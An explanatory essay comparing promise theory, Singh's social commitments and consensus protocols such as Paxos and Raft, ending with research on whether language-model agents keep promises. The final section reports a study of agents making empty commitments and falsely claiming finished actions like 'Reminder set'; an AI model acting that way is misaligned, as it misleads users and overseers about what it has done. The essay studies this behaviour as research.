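1. **A rule about another agent doesn't cause its behaviour.** Somebody can write that a whole group of machines must supply data within ten milliseconds, but each machine's own side still decides what it does. Burgess concludes that logic can verify whether machines comply but can't show how to get them to. In his 2006 slides, he put this as "Need an architect, not an art critic".
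2. **Rules from different sources can conflict where nobody sees it.** Bergstra and Burgess call obligations non-local, because many parties may issue them. The agent that has to obey can't resolve a conflict without talking to all of those parties.
3. **A promise puts each constraint where the information and control are.** Its source is a single agent, which can compare the promise with its others and change whichever it likes.

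The first step is correct, but a list of promises doesn't make any machine act either. Each promise is made by the agent that can act on it, though, so it is usually better evidence of what will happen than somebody else's rule.

Bergstra and Burgess overstate the third step when they say that obligations can be inconsistent but promises cannot. An agent can promise to be in Oslo and Amsterdam at the same time, and the two repair programs with different plans for the salary file also made conflicting promises. Bergstra and Burgess qualify the claim by saying that promises from different agents can't conflict if each agent has overriding control over what it promises. By that standard, at least one of the repair programs promised more than it controlled. This diagnosis is useful, but it comes from inspecting the promises, so it doesn't guarantee that promises will be consistent.

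### One conflict, worked both ways

Suppose a hospital sends samples and patient records to an outside laboratory. The hospital requires laboratories to delete its records after 30 days, while the regulator requires them to keep records for five years. A program given both rules would detect the contradiction immediately, but the hospital and the regulator wrote their rules separately, and each may not have read the other's. The laboratory is subject to both rules and cannot change either. On day 30 it must break one of them, unless another rule ranks the regulator above the hospital.

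In the promise version, the laboratory has already promised the regulator that it will keep records for five years. When the hospital asks for a promise to delete them after 30 days, the laboratory sees that it could not keep both promises. It declines and offers something else:

- laboratory → regulator: +keep records for five years
- laboratory → hospital: +lock records after 30 days, delete them after five years
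- hospital → laboratory: −lock records after 30 days, delete them after five years

The conflict comes to light before the hospital sends any records, because the laboratory knows about both demands and has to say what it will do. This is an advantage, but it depends on the laboratory checking whether the demands conflict, since a careless laboratory might promise to meet both.

The promises also don't determine which demand should take priority. The laboratory turned down the hospital instead of the regulator because the regulator can close the laboratory. Ranking the regulator above the hospital in the same way would have resolved the conflict between the rules.

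Burgess treats the read-only file in a writable directory similarly. The files in the directory promise each other to have the same permissions, so a file that promises a user something different visibly contradicts its own earlier promise. He leaves a person to decide which promise is right.

Burgess also discusses the instruction "you may have this, but don't pass it on." Suppose the hospital says this to the laboratory about a patient's record, and the third party is an insurer. In Burgess's solution, the hospital promises the insurer that it won't send the record, and the laboratory promises the hospital that it won't send it either. He says this exposes a fault in the original instruction, since the hospital never promised to withhold the record from the insurer. But the hospital may have good reason to send the insurer a record that the laboratory should not. In that case, the laboratory's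 promise to the hospital is enough.

### Do promises create obligations?

Many philosophers would say that the laboratory now owes the hospital locked records, and that a theory that treats its promise only as information leaves out the most important part. Bergstra and Burgess summarise several such views. Atiyah, who wrote on promises and the law, held that a promise leads to an obligation backed by the threat of retaliation, though he noticed that people also promise to do things they are already obliged to do. The philosopher Scanlon examined when promises create obligations between people capable of moral reflection.

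Bergstra and Burgess disagree with these philosophers less than they first appear to. They accept that an obligation goes with each promise, although it may be an empty one. They reject what they call *obligationism*, the view that promises have a unique power to create an obligation for the promiser and that this obligation is all there is to a promise. They hold that a large class of promises, though not all, can be explained without the concept of obligation. Their exception is a witness's promise in court to tell the truth. Only a promise can create the witness's obligation, and they don't claim that anyone could fully understand the promise without that obligation.

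Their arguments vary in strength. "I promise that the cat got fed" is about the past, so it can't be expressed as an obligation to act. This counts against the second claim, although a philosopher could reply that the speaker is giving an assurance, not a promise in the usual sense. They also argue that deceptive promises disprove any necessary link with obligation. But most people would say that a neighbour who lied about planning to feed the cat was still obliged to feed it, and would blame the neighbour for not feeding it as well as for lying.

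Bergstra and Burgess also cite an anthropological report of communities where people don't promise, because they don't regard promises as binding. They suggest this shows that a society could have promises without obligations. The report seems to better support the opposite view, since people who didn't regard promises as binding didn't make them.

The dispute matters more for remedies than for prediction. A supplier's record of 18 on-time deliveries out of 20 helps a buyer predict the next delivery, but doesn't determine whether the buyer can demand a refund if that delivery fails. Bergstra and Burgess say their theory pays less attention to morality and law, but they don't deny that obligations matter in contracts. Someone drafting a contract therefore has to include obligations, even though someone modelling reliability can leave them out.

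### Threats, duties and penalties

*Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2014) classes impositions as voluntary methods of cooperation, in which penalties for non-compliance play no role. But its first example of an imposition is a demand for 50 bitcoin within a week, backed by a threat to attack the recipient's websites with 10,000 hijacked computers. In August 2026, Burgess wrote that people can be subordinate to legal authority only by mutual consent, "even under threat of force".

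"Voluntary" here means only that the agent makes the decision itself, as in the case of the worker who follows orders for fear of losing their home. That meaning is enough to predict whether the websites' owner will pay, call the police or move the sites, but a judge deciding whether the owner paid freely needs the everyday meaning. A modeller can avoid confusion by writing "decided by the owner" for the technical sense.

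Some duties shouldn't depend on consent. Bergstra and Burgess advise that a law-giver who wants compliance should obtain a promise from the agent. This makes sense for a laboratory applying for a licence, but a driver who refuses to promise to obey the speed limit should still have to obey it.

Bergstra and Burgess give a better answer in the same paper. They suggest that an authority issuing an obligation in effect promises to act as if everyone covered by it had promised to comply. The state treats the driver as having promised to obey the limit, and fines the driver on that basis. This is consistent with the tenet that agents promise only their own behaviour, and it explains why refusing doesn't help the driver, though not what entitles the state to treat people this way.

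Drivers can break a rule even when they can't decline the duty it imposes, so a railway that can't tolerate a train passing a red signal needs an automatic brake as well as a rule for drivers. Promise theory rightly advises relying on a promise from the component that can stop the train. But the public may still need a rule that makes the railway fit the brake, because a company short of money might prefer not to promise one. Burgess himself calls policy imposed by humans the natural choice for machines.

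He also says that impositions are generally ineffective, because agents are either unable or unwilling to comply. He gives no measurements, and in the same passage he describes courts punishing offenders as a deterrent. A fine can't help a laboratory that is unable to comply because its disks have failed, but it may persuade one that is unwilling because it wants to save money on storage.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating a cooperative partner earns 5 points instead of 3. Suppose an outside authority catches a cheat with probability q and imposes a fine of F points. The expected fine is qF, so cheating leaves an agent worse off on average when qF is greater than 2. The fine must be above 4 points if the authority catches half of all cheats, and above 20 if it catches one in ten. Unlike the threat of losing future trade, fines work between strangers who meet only once. They fail if nobody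 can detect the cheating, or if the cheat has no money to pay.

### Social commitments

Researchers on multi-agent systems, which consist of several interacting programs, have developed a related idea that keeps the element of obligation. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a social commitment as C(x, y, G, p):

- x is the *debtor*, who has to bring something about.
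- y is the *creditor*, to whom the debtor owes it.
- G is the *context group*, whose norms apply and which can settle disputes.
- p is the *discharge condition*, which satisfies the commitment once it is true.

The term "commitment" can mislead because Bergstra and Burgess use it for a private decision that an agent need not announce, while Singh uses it for a relationship between parties. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh (2008) explains a practical commitment as one agent "being obliged to another to bring about a condition", so his meaning includes the obligation that Bergstra and Burgess set aside.

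Later versions divide the condition into what must happen first and what the debtor must then do. Suppose a shop commits to delivering a book if the customer pays £20. With the life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, the commitment can go through these states:

| Event | State of the shop's commitment |
|---|---|
| The shop makes the offer | Conditional |
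| The customer pays | Detached: the shop now owes the book |
| The book arrives | Satisfied |
| The shop cancels before payment | Terminated |
| The shop cancels after payment | Violated |
| The customer releases the shop | Terminated |
| The time for payment runs out | Expired |

In Bergstra and Burgess's 2014 account, a promise lasts until the promiser keeps, breaks or withdraws it, or until it becomes outdated. The customer cannot release the shop from its promise. The customer can withdraw their acceptance, which stops the book from changing hands, but the shop's promise stays on the list. The list also has only one word for withdrawals before and after payment, although a withdrawal after payment leaves the customer £20 worse off.

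Singh allows either the creditor or the context group to release a debtor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI assistants that serve a whole team. A creditor can also assign a commitment, for example by having the book sent to a friend, who then becomes the creditor. Another shop can take over the debtor's role, but the original debtor remains ultimately responsible, according to *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019). In promise theory, each of these changes requires new promises.

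The context group has some of the functions of a court. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of eBay, which might penalise a seller that doesn't ship the goods. The group also allows the notation to express rules. Singh's 1999 ontology represents "ought" as a commitment to the group itself that the debtor can't cancel. Each laboratory would then owe it to the community to follow the regulator's five-year rule, and only the community could release the laboratory from that commitment. Rules and promises can therefore share one notation, and differ in who the creditor is and who can end them.

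Singh also wants a public standard of compliance. Earlier languages for software agents defined a message by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Singh (1999) objected in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that nobody can uniformly determine what independently built agents believe and intend. Liu (2026) summarises the criticism in *The Civilization Framework* as saying that something isn't a standard if nobody can test compliance with it. Promise theory largely escapes this criticism, because a promise is an announced intention, whatever the promiser privately intends. But it leaves each agent to judge whether the promise was kept, while Singh requires the condition to be true or false in the world.

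This leaves less to disagree about. Whether £100 was in the supplier's account at five o'clock on Friday has one correct answer, even if the customer and the supplier believe different things. But somebody still has to check, and eBay may know less about a missing parcel than the buyer does.

Social commitments don't record whether the recipient will accept what is offered, as promise theory does. A debtor can create a commitment alone, so C(x, y, G, p) doesn't show whether the customer will be at home to take the book. An analyst could extend either notation to cover what it lacks. In their usual forms, promises are the better starting point for finding out whether a system can work, and commitments are better for finding out who owes what to whom.

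### Which to use

The choice depends mainly on who controls the agent, whether anybody can detect a breach, and whether a refusal is tolerable.

A firm that owns its servers can impose a backup schedule on them. When another company controls the agent, a rule has little effect until that company accepts it or someone with power over it enforces the rule. A firm can also have less control than it appears to, as when two of its departments administer the same server. It then helps to write down what each department will do.

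Both methods depend on detecting breaches, but imposed rules depend on it more. A buyer who suspects a supplier of cheating can leave on weak evidence, because the buyer doesn't have to convince anyone else. An authority that imposes fines usually needs evidence that a third party will accept.

An agent's refusal is tolerable when another agent can do the job or when the job can wait. If neither is true, asking for a promise lets the agent block work that the system needs.

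| Task | Who controls the agent? | Can anyone detect a breach? | Is refusal tolerable? | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backing up a firm's own servers | The firm | Yes | No | Imposed setting with automatic repair |
| Delivering a shop's books | The courier | Yes, the customer can | Yes, if there are other couriers | Promises |
| Keeping test records for five years | The laboratory | Yes, at an inspection | No | Rule with penalties |
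| Not showing records to an insurer | The laboratory | Rarely | No | Rule, and remove names from the records |

In the last case, neither a rule nor a promise gives much assurance, because a laboratory that expects to escape detection has little to fear from a fine or a loss of trust. The hospital is therefore better off sending records that would be of little use to the insurer.

Many arrangements combine the two methods. A regulator can require every laboratory to publish a promise about how quickly it will return results, but let each laboratory choose the number of days. Agents can also promise in advance to follow somebody else's rules, as followers do when they give a leader a mandate. Bergstra and colleagues add a rule for passing such promises on. If a manager promises a customer that a clerk will do a job, and the clerk has promised to comply with the manager, then the clerk has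 in effect promised the job to the customer. A general promise to comply is convenient, but it can commit the clerk to jobs they have never heard of, so it should state its limits.

Rules have the clearest advantage when it matters less which choice agents make than that they all make the same one. Drivers can use either side of the road, but they can't negotiate a side with each oncoming car. Machines that keep copies of the same data have a similar problem, and consensus protocols such as Paxos and Raft solve it by giving them a common set of rules.

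## What Paxos and Raft require of every agent

Suppose a bank keeps copies of a £100 account on five machines, so that it can carry on if one or two fail. Two branches send withdrawals at almost the same moment, one for £80 and the other for £50. The bank can pay whichever comes first, but not both. If some machines receive the £80 withdrawal first and the others receive the £50 withdrawal first, the copies will disagree about the balance. It hardly matters which order the machines settle on, as long as they all settle on the same one. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), in a guide to Paxos, points out that no value is objectively right or wrong here and only agreement counts.

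This is the *consensus problem*. Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, sets out what a solution must do. (Leslie Lamport is the computer scientist who devised Paxos.) Safety has three parts:

- The machines choose only a value that somebody proposed, which excludes the trick of building in the answer beforehand.
- They never choose two values.
- No machine concludes that they have chosen a value unless they have.

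Progress means that they eventually choose some proposed value and can find out what it is.

The same problem arises whenever several machines must agree on something, such as which one holds a lock, which one is in charge, or what the next ledger entry is. Google's *Managing Critical State*, a chapter on running large services, describes a pair of file servers that must never both write to the same files. Each server sent the other regular signals. If the signals stopped, the server that noticed ordered its partner to shut down and took over the files. On a slow network, both servers could do this at once. If the orders got lost, both stayed active and could corrupt the files, and if both orders arrived, both servers shut down. A server can't tell whether a silent partner has stopped or is just slow, so it can't use missing signals to determine which server is in charge.

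### One value with Paxos

The easiest solution is to have a single machine accept the first proposal it receives. This is safe, but if that machine breaks down, the others have to wait for it. Five machines could vote instead, but if each accepts the first value it receives, two may accept v, two may accept w, and the fifth may then stop. The other four can't find out how it voted, so they can't determine whether either value has a majority.

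Paxos therefore lets machines accept more than one proposal, and numbers the proposals to keep them in order. *Proposers* put values forward and *acceptors* vote on them, though one machine can do both jobs. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Prepare.** A proposer picks a number n that no other proposer will use, and sends it to the acceptors.
2. **Promise.** An acceptor that has not already answered a higher number promises never again to accept a proposal numbered below n. It also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far, if any.
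3. **Accept request.** Once a majority has replied, the proposer sends out a proposal with the number n and a value. If any reply reported an earlier proposal, the proposer must use the value of the highest-numbered one. Otherwise it can use its own.
4. **Accept.** Each acceptor accepts the proposal unless it has meanwhile answered a prepare request with a higher number.

The machines have chosen a value once a majority has accepted the same numbered proposal. The number needed is the *quorum*, which is three in a group of five. Machines can easily avoid using each other's proposal numbers. In a scheme from *Paxos*, a set of Harvard course notes, one of five machines would use 5, 10, 15 and so on, the next would use 6, 11, 16 and so on, and the rest would follow the same pattern.

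The bank's machines are labelled A to E. Proposer P is set to propose v, "£80 first". It prepares number 1 with A, B and C, none of which has accepted anything, and all three then accept v. The machines have now chosen v, but P crashes before announcing it. Proposer Q is set to propose w, "£50 first", and prepares number 2 with C, D and E. D and E have nothing to report, but C reports v, so Q has to propose v under number 2 instead of w, which spreads the existing decision.

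Suppose instead that only A has accepted v when the network delays P's other messages. Q prepares number 2 with C, D and E. None has accepted anything, so Q proposes w and all three accept it. P's old messages then arrive at B and C. B never heard from Q, so it accepts v. C refuses, because it promised Q to accept nothing numbered below 2. If C had accepted v, the machines would have chosen both values, v with A, B and C, and w with C, D and E. The report in step 2 covers only past acceptances, and others may still follow. As Lamport explains, a proposer can't predict these, so it controls them by asking for a promise.

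A proposer that hears of several accepted values must propose the one with the highest number. Suppose a third proposer hears from A about v, numbered 1, and from C about w, numbered 2. It must propose w. Whoever issued number 2 had first heard from a majority. None of that majority had accepted v, or the proposer would have had to use it, and all of them promised to accept nothing numbered below 2. So v can never get a majority under number 1, but w may already have one under number 2. Lampson (2001), in *The ABCD's of Paxos*, describes the key idea as being that a proposer can proceed without knowing whether an earlier round reached a decision, as long as it knows either that the round never can or which value the round would decide on if it did.

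All this takes two exchanges of messages with a majority and three writes to disk, according to The Morning Paper's *Distributed consensus revised*, a summary of Heidi Howard's doctoral thesis. Lamport's original account, *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998), presented the algorithm as the rediscovered customs of a Greek island parliament whose members kept wandering out of the chamber. Lamport says the story distracted readers so much that they missed the algorithm.

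### A series of decisions with Raft

A bank needs to settle the order of every transaction. Its machines can do this by keeping a log and agreeing on which transaction goes in each position. If every machine starts from the same state and runs the same transactions in the same order, they will all end in the same state.

Paxos can fill a log by running once for each position, but Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout found it hard to build on, and took almost a year to understand it fully. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, present Raft as a replacement that starts from the log and puts one machine in charge of it:

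1. **Terms.** Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each. Every message carries its sender's term. A leader that receives a higher number than its own stands down.
2. **Election.** The leader sends regular signals to the other machines, its followers. A follower that receives none for a randomly set time, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds, starts a new term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each machine has one vote per term and refuses it to a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. A candidate with votes from a majority becomes leader.
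3. **Log replication.** The leader adds each new command to its log and sends it to the followers, along with the position and term of the entry before it. If a follower's log doesn't match at that point, the follower refuses. The leader then steps back until it finds a match, and replaces everything after it with its own entries.
4. **Commitment.** Once a majority has stored an entry from the leader's current term, that entry and all earlier ones count as committed. The leader then carries out the command and answers the client.

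A log is more up to date than another if its last entry comes from a later term, or if the terms are equal and it is longer.

Ongaro and Ousterhout show that an entry from an earlier term can be overwritten even after three machines out of five have stored it. Suppose A leads term 2, copies an entry to B and crashes. E wins term 3 with votes from C and D, puts a different entry in the same position of its own log, and crashes too. A comes back, wins term 4 and copies its old entry to C, so three machines now hold it. If A crashes again, E can still win an election, because its last entry is from term 3 and theirs are from term 2. E would then overwrite the entry on all three, and if A had already told a customer that the withdrawal had gone through, that would have been wrong. A therefore has to wait to confirm the withdrawal until a majority has stored an entry from term 4, after which E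 can't win.

In a test with 43 students who studied both protocols, 33 answered questions about Raft better than questions about Paxos. A later comparison, quoted in the Harvard notes, found no significant difference in how easy the two protocols are to understand. Whether or not Raft is easier to understand, it requires much the same of the machines as Paxos does.

### Why majorities prevent two decisions

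Any two groups of three machines out of five share at least one member, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. In general, two quorums of q machines out of n share at least 2q − n members. With quorums of two, machines A and B could choose one value while D and E chose another. With quorums of three, if a broken cable separates A and B from the rest, only C, D and E can make decisions until somebody repairs it. Adding a sixth machine raises the quorum to four, so the group can still lose only two.

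The shared machine uses its records to prevent a second decision. In Paxos, suppose it receives P's accept request for v and Q's higher-numbered prepare request. If P's arrives first, the machine accepts v and then reports v to Q. If Q's arrives first, the machine promises to refuse lower numbers and then rejects P's request. Either way, the two proposers can't get majorities for different values. In Raft, the shared machine has stored the committed entry, so it refuses to vote for any candidate whose log is behind its own.

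Majorities are sufficient for this but not necessary. According to *Relaxed Paxos* (2022), an earlier variant called Flexible Paxos showed that not every pair of quorums needs to overlap. The quorum that answers a prepare request has to overlap with the quorums that accept proposals, but two accepting quorums don't have to overlap with each other. Five machines could therefore use four for preparing and two for accepting, since 4 + 2 is more than 5. Everyday decisions would need only two machines, but replacing a failed proposer would need four, so it would work only if no more than one machine was down. *A Generalised Solution to Distributed Consensus* (Howard and Mortier, 2019) proves more generally that the usual quorum rules are stricter than necessary.

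### A forgotten answer

Paxos and Raft tolerate a good deal. Machines can stop, run slowly or restart, and messages can arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all. In return, the protocols assume that:

- Every machine that answers follows the same rules.
- It stores its answer before sending it, and still has it after a restart.
- Messages that arrive are the ones that a participant sent, without corruption.
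- All the machines use the same list of members, so that they agree on what a majority is.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe Lamport's imaginary legislators as "well-intentioned", but good intentions are not enough if a machine loses its records. Take three acceptors, A, B and C, with a quorum of two:

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P proposes v under number 1 | Accepts v | Accepts v | Receives nothing |
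| B restarts with an empty disk | Still has v | Has no record | Has no record |
| Q prepares number 2 with B and C | Receives nothing | Reports nothing | Reports nothing |
| Q proposes w under number 2 | Receives nothing | Accepts w | Accepts w |

A and B chose v, and then B and C chose w. If the value is the holder of a lock, two programs now act as if they hold it. P, Q, A and C all followed every rule. B could have caused the same result by deliberately concealing its earlier acceptance, but a power cut is enough if B's disk confirmed a write that it hadn't finished. Restoring B from last night's backup would also be enough. A program that keeps its earlier answers only in a language model's limited context would run the same risk.

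B must also remember its promises, even if it has accepted nothing. Suppose P prepares number 1 with A and B, and Q then prepares number 2 with B and C. B restarts and forgets its promise to Q. P's accept request reaches A and B, and both accept v. Q's accept request then reaches B and C, and both accept w. Again the machines have chosen two values. In Raft, a machine that forgot its vote could vote again in the same term, and that term could then have two leaders.

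The safe course for B after losing its records is to stop replying. Q would then need its second reply from A, which would report v. If A was also unavailable, Q would have to wait, but nobody would pay out the same money twice. Lampson writes that a stopped machine can only prevent the system from doing anything, while a faulty one can make it do the wrong thing. An administrator who replaces B's disk should therefore not put B back under its old name. The other machines can instead remove B from the list of members, then add it as a new member once it has copied their records.

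Five machines with quorums of three would still have the problem, although an unlucky combination of replies would be less likely. If A, B and C choose v and Q then asks C, D and E, the decision depends entirely on C.

### The price of tolerating false answers

A participant that follows the rules until it stops has a *crash fault*. One that behaves arbitrarily, for example by sending different answers to different machines, has a *Byzantine fault*. For a system to tolerate Byzantine faults, any two quorums must share enough machines that at least one of the shared machines follows the rules.

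Lampson derives the number of machines this takes. Let f be the largest number that may behave arbitrarily, and s the largest number that may fail in any way, including by not answering. A group of n machines can count on answers from only n − s of them, so the quorum q can be at most n − s. The overlap of two quorums, which is at least 2q − n, must be greater than f. Substituting q = n − s gives n > f + 2s, so the smallest group has f + 2s + 1 machines and a quorum of f + s + 1.

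If machines only ever stop, f is 0 and the group needs 2s + 1. If every failure may be Byzantine, s equals f and it needs 3f + 1:

| Failures to tolerate | Machines if they only stop | Quorum | Machines if they may do anything | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

The formula also covers mixtures of failure types. To tolerate up to two failures, at most one of them Byzantine, a group needs six machines and quorums of four.

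Adding a fourth machine doesn't make ordinary Paxos safe against false answers. Suppose A, B and C have chosen v under number 1, and Q prepares number 6 with B, C and D. C correctly reports v, but B falsely reports that it accepted w under number 5. Under Paxos, Q must propose the value reported with the highest number, so it proposes w even though v was already chosen. A Byzantine protocol therefore has to require evidence for such reports. If at most f machines can break the rules, then when f + 1 machines independently make the same statement, at least one of them is following the rules. The protocol also has to handle a proposer that sends v to some machines and w to others. Lampson describes a protocol that does this, which Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov built on the same sequence of numbered rounds.

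These totals are based on the assumption that any f machines are equally likely to fail together. But ten machines running the same program may all have the same bug, and then planning for three failures doesn't help. Knowing which machines might fail together can also reduce the number of machines needed. Lampson imagines a system that Intel and Microsoft run jointly, in which all of one company's machines might deviate, but never machines from both. If each company supplies five machines and a quorum needs three from each, any two quorums share at least one machine from each company, and one of those two must be following the rules. The ten machines can therefore avoid contradictory decisions even if five of them deviate, compared with three under the general formula. But either company can halt the system by switching off three of its own machines.

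Google says Byzantine failures are less common than crashes and take more resources to handle. A firm can reasonably plan only for crashes when it owns all the machines and has tested the program they run. This is less reasonable when the participants belong to rivals, or when nobody can check what their programs will do.

### Why progress has no guarantee

Neither Paxos nor Raft can guarantee that it will reach a decision. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this if messages may take any length of time and even one machine may stop. Roughly, they showed that a group can start with either outcome possible, and that an unlucky series of delays can keep both possible for ever, even if every message eventually arrives.

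Lamport shows how two Paxos proposers, P and Q, can block each other indefinitely without either breaking a rule. P prepares number 1, but before it can send its proposal, Q prepares number 2 with the same acceptors. They refuse P's proposal, so P prepares number 3, and they then refuse Q's. Raft has a similar problem when several followers stand for election at the same time and split the vote.

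The usual remedy is to let one proposer go ahead and make the others wait a random time before competing with it. The Harvard notes suggest waiting 10 to 20 times as long as a message's round trip. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a machine would wait between half a second and a second. Two machines may still start together, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* states the condition for success as a single working leader in contact with enough working machines for long enough.

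Like the method that failed for Google's file servers, this one treats silence as a sign of failure, but a mistake has different consequences. A file server that wrongly concluded its partner had stopped began writing to the files. A Paxos machine that makes the same mistake starts another round, but it still can't get its own value past a majority that has accepted something else. The mistake can therefore delay a decision but can't produce two.

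### The protocol as a list of promises

The Morning Paper lists ten properties from Howard's thesis, five for proposers and five for acceptors, from which she proves that Paxos works. Each concerns one agent's own behaviour, so they translate easily into promises. The main ones are these, together with two that affect only speed:

| Promise | If an agent breaks it |
|---|---|
| proposer → acceptors: +use a number nobody else uses | Two values can circulate under one number |
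| proposer → acceptors: +propose only after replies from a majority | The proposer can miss an earlier decision |
| acceptor → proposer: +report my highest-numbered accepted proposal | The proposer can replace a chosen value |
| proposer → acceptor: −report my highest-numbered accepted proposal | The proposer can replace a chosen value, although it knew about it |
| acceptor → proposer: +accept nothing numbered below n | A late proposal can get a second majority |
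| acceptor → everyone: +keep my records through a restart | Any of the acceptor's other promises can fail |
| acceptor → proposer: +answer your requests | The decision takes longer |
| proposer → other proposers: +wait before competing | The decision takes longer |

The list fits promise theory in several ways. No machine promises anything on another's behalf. A prepare request is an imposition unless the acceptor has promised to answer, and Lamport says that an acceptor can ignore any request without making the result unsafe. Acceptors are therefore free to refuse, but not to answer falsely, or to answer and then act as if they hadn't. Burgess similarly says that cooperating agents give up part of their autonomy for the benefit of the group when they make promises to it.

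However, a Paxos promise is stricter than one in promise theory, where an agent can always withdraw. An acceptor that has promised to refuse numbers below 2 can later promise to refuse numbers below 3, but it can never go back to accepting number 1. It can leave the group only if it stops responding. Paxos also leaves no room for individual assessment. The supplier and the customer could disagree about a late payment and carry on trading, but Paxos fails if a proposer acts on its own view of which reports matter. A proposer that distrusts B can still safely ignore B's reply, as long as it hears from a majority without B.

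The proof shows that the participants will never choose two values as long as they keep these promises. This is much stronger than an estimate from an agent's record because it covers every possible order of messages and crashes, but it doesn't cover what happens if B forgets. Writing the protocol as promises makes the proof's condition easier to see and gives an engineer a list of things to check, such as whether B's disk really stores what it confirms. Promise theory has no theorem for what happens when a check fails. If B's records survive 999 restarts in 1,000, somebody still has to work out how often the restart that loses them will coincide with a decision that depends on B.

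The protocol's proof also doesn't automatically apply to a program based on the protocol. Ongaro and Ousterhout quote the builders of Chubby, Google's locking service, who found such large gaps between Paxos as described and what a working system needs that they expected to end up with an unproven protocol.

Burgess is doubtful about consensus as a general aim. His *Spacetimes with Semantics* (2014) calls expecting consensus a weak strategy for an observer, and gives the example of four agents trying to arrange a meeting. D and B promise each other Tuesday, while D and C promise each other Thursday. Each pair agrees, but the four can't all meet. Listing the promises shows that D should not have accepted both days, but it doesn't pick a day or help the others find out what D had agreed to if D stops answering, which are the problems Paxos solves.

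Burgess and Gerlits (2022), in *Continuous Integration of Data Histories into Consistent Namespaces*, propose a way to keep shared data in order without voting on every change. They call Paxos a "quorum solver" and distinguish agreeing on a value from giving everybody a consistent view of data. In their design, machines record changes locally and pass them up a hierarchy. Agents higher up give the changes version numbers according to a fixed policy for interleaving them, and readers see each change after a delay. But each parent is a single point of reference for the machines below it, much like the single acceptor. If a parent stops, its group must wait or settle on a replacement, and doing that safely is again a consensus problem.

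### Tasks that can do without it

Many tasks don't need a single order of events. Suppose five machines each keep a list of customers who have reported a fault, and the lists only grow. Any two machines can merge their lists by keeping every name that appears on either. The order and grouping of the merges don't affect the result, and neither does merging the same list twice. As long as every addition eventually reaches every machine, all five will end up with the same list without voting. Data with these properties is called *mergeable*.

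Some data becomes mergeable if the machines store it differently. Suppose A and B both count visitors, and each has a total of 10. If each counts one more visitor and they then merge by keeping the larger total, they get 11 instead of 12. They can avoid this by keeping a separate count for each machine. If A has counted 3 visitors and B has counted 5, the total is 8. When they exchange counts, they keep the larger figure for each machine, so an old message that gives B's count as 4 changes nothing.

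Deletion is harder because if A removes a customer from the list and then merges the list with B's older copy, the name comes back. A can store a note that it removed the name, and merge the notes as well. But the notes pile up, and A can't safely discard one until every machine has received it.

The two withdrawals can't be merged like this, because the rule that the balance mustn't fall below zero depends on both. If one machine approves £80 and another approves £50 before they exchange records, the merged records will show the account £30 overdrawn. The bank could divide the balance in advance and let each branch pay out up to £50 without asking. The £50 withdrawal could then go ahead at once, but the branch with the £80 withdrawal would first have to obtain another £30 from the other branch's share.

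A common shortcut is to keep whichever change has the latest timestamp. This makes the copies match, but Google warns that clocks on different machines always drift apart. If one machine's clock is five minutes fast, its changes will override any that other machines make in the next five minutes. Google also quotes its engineer Jeff Shute, who found that developers spent much of their time building complicated and error-prone ways to cope with out-of-date data. Even so, Howard and Mortier report that many working systems give up strict consistency for speed and availability.

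Other tasks avoid the problem because each item has only one owner. CFEngine's machines don't need to vote on the permissions of a salary file, because each manages its own copy, and it does no serious harm if some machines adopt a new policy a few minutes before others.

How far to avoid consensus depends partly on how well it performs, and the sources differ on this. According to The Morning Paper, consensus groups often have only three or five members because each extra member slows them down considerably. In *Spacetime-Entangled Networks (I)*, Borrill, Burgess and colleagues (2018) consider consensus effective for small amounts of data over small regions. Google relies on consensus for many of its demanding systems and rejects the common view that it is too slow for them. These positions are compatible, because a very large system can use many small groups, or use one group only for rare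 decisions.

The bank could do this by having five machines choose which machine owns each account and letting the owner handle withdrawals alone. This avoids a vote on every withdrawal, but an owner that pauses for a minute may keep approving withdrawals after the group has replaced it. Numbering the owners, as Raft numbers its terms, solves this if the payout system promises to refuse instructions from any owner with a number lower than the highest it has received. The payout system must also keep that number through a restart.

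## Whether language-model agents keep promises and reach agreement

Paxos works only if every machine keeps its promises, which programmers can largely ensure by writing the promises into code. A language-model agent is harder to predict because the model writes the promise in one step and chooses the action in another, and the action may not match the promise. In 2026, several research groups ran experiments that bear on whether such agents can keep the promises they make, whether they keep the ones they can, and whether several agents can agree on one answer. The results depend heavily on the model and the task.

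### Promises without the means to keep them

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an *empty commitment* as a promise to act later that nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out. For example, a chatbot asked for a reminder to pay the rent might reply "I'll remind you at 9 am tomorrow", even though it runs only when somebody writes to it and so won't be running at nine. Promise theory still counts this as a promise, just as it counts the false current rating on Burgess's power supply.

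An agent's promise can be empty because the agent lacks a tool ("I'll email you the summary"), because it won't be running at the right time, or because somebody else would have to act ("A colleague will call you back") and the agent can't ask them. The promise about the colleague also breaks promise theory's main rule, since the agent is promising someone else's behaviour. In all three cases, an engineer can find the fault before the promise is due by comparing the reply with the list of tools.

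Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and things to remember next time. They tried the requests in five setups. One had no tools and one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The others added a scheduler, a memory store or a ticket system for passing work to people. Besides empty commitments, they counted as failures false reports of a finished action ("Reminder set") and promises for which the agent had a tool but didn't use it.

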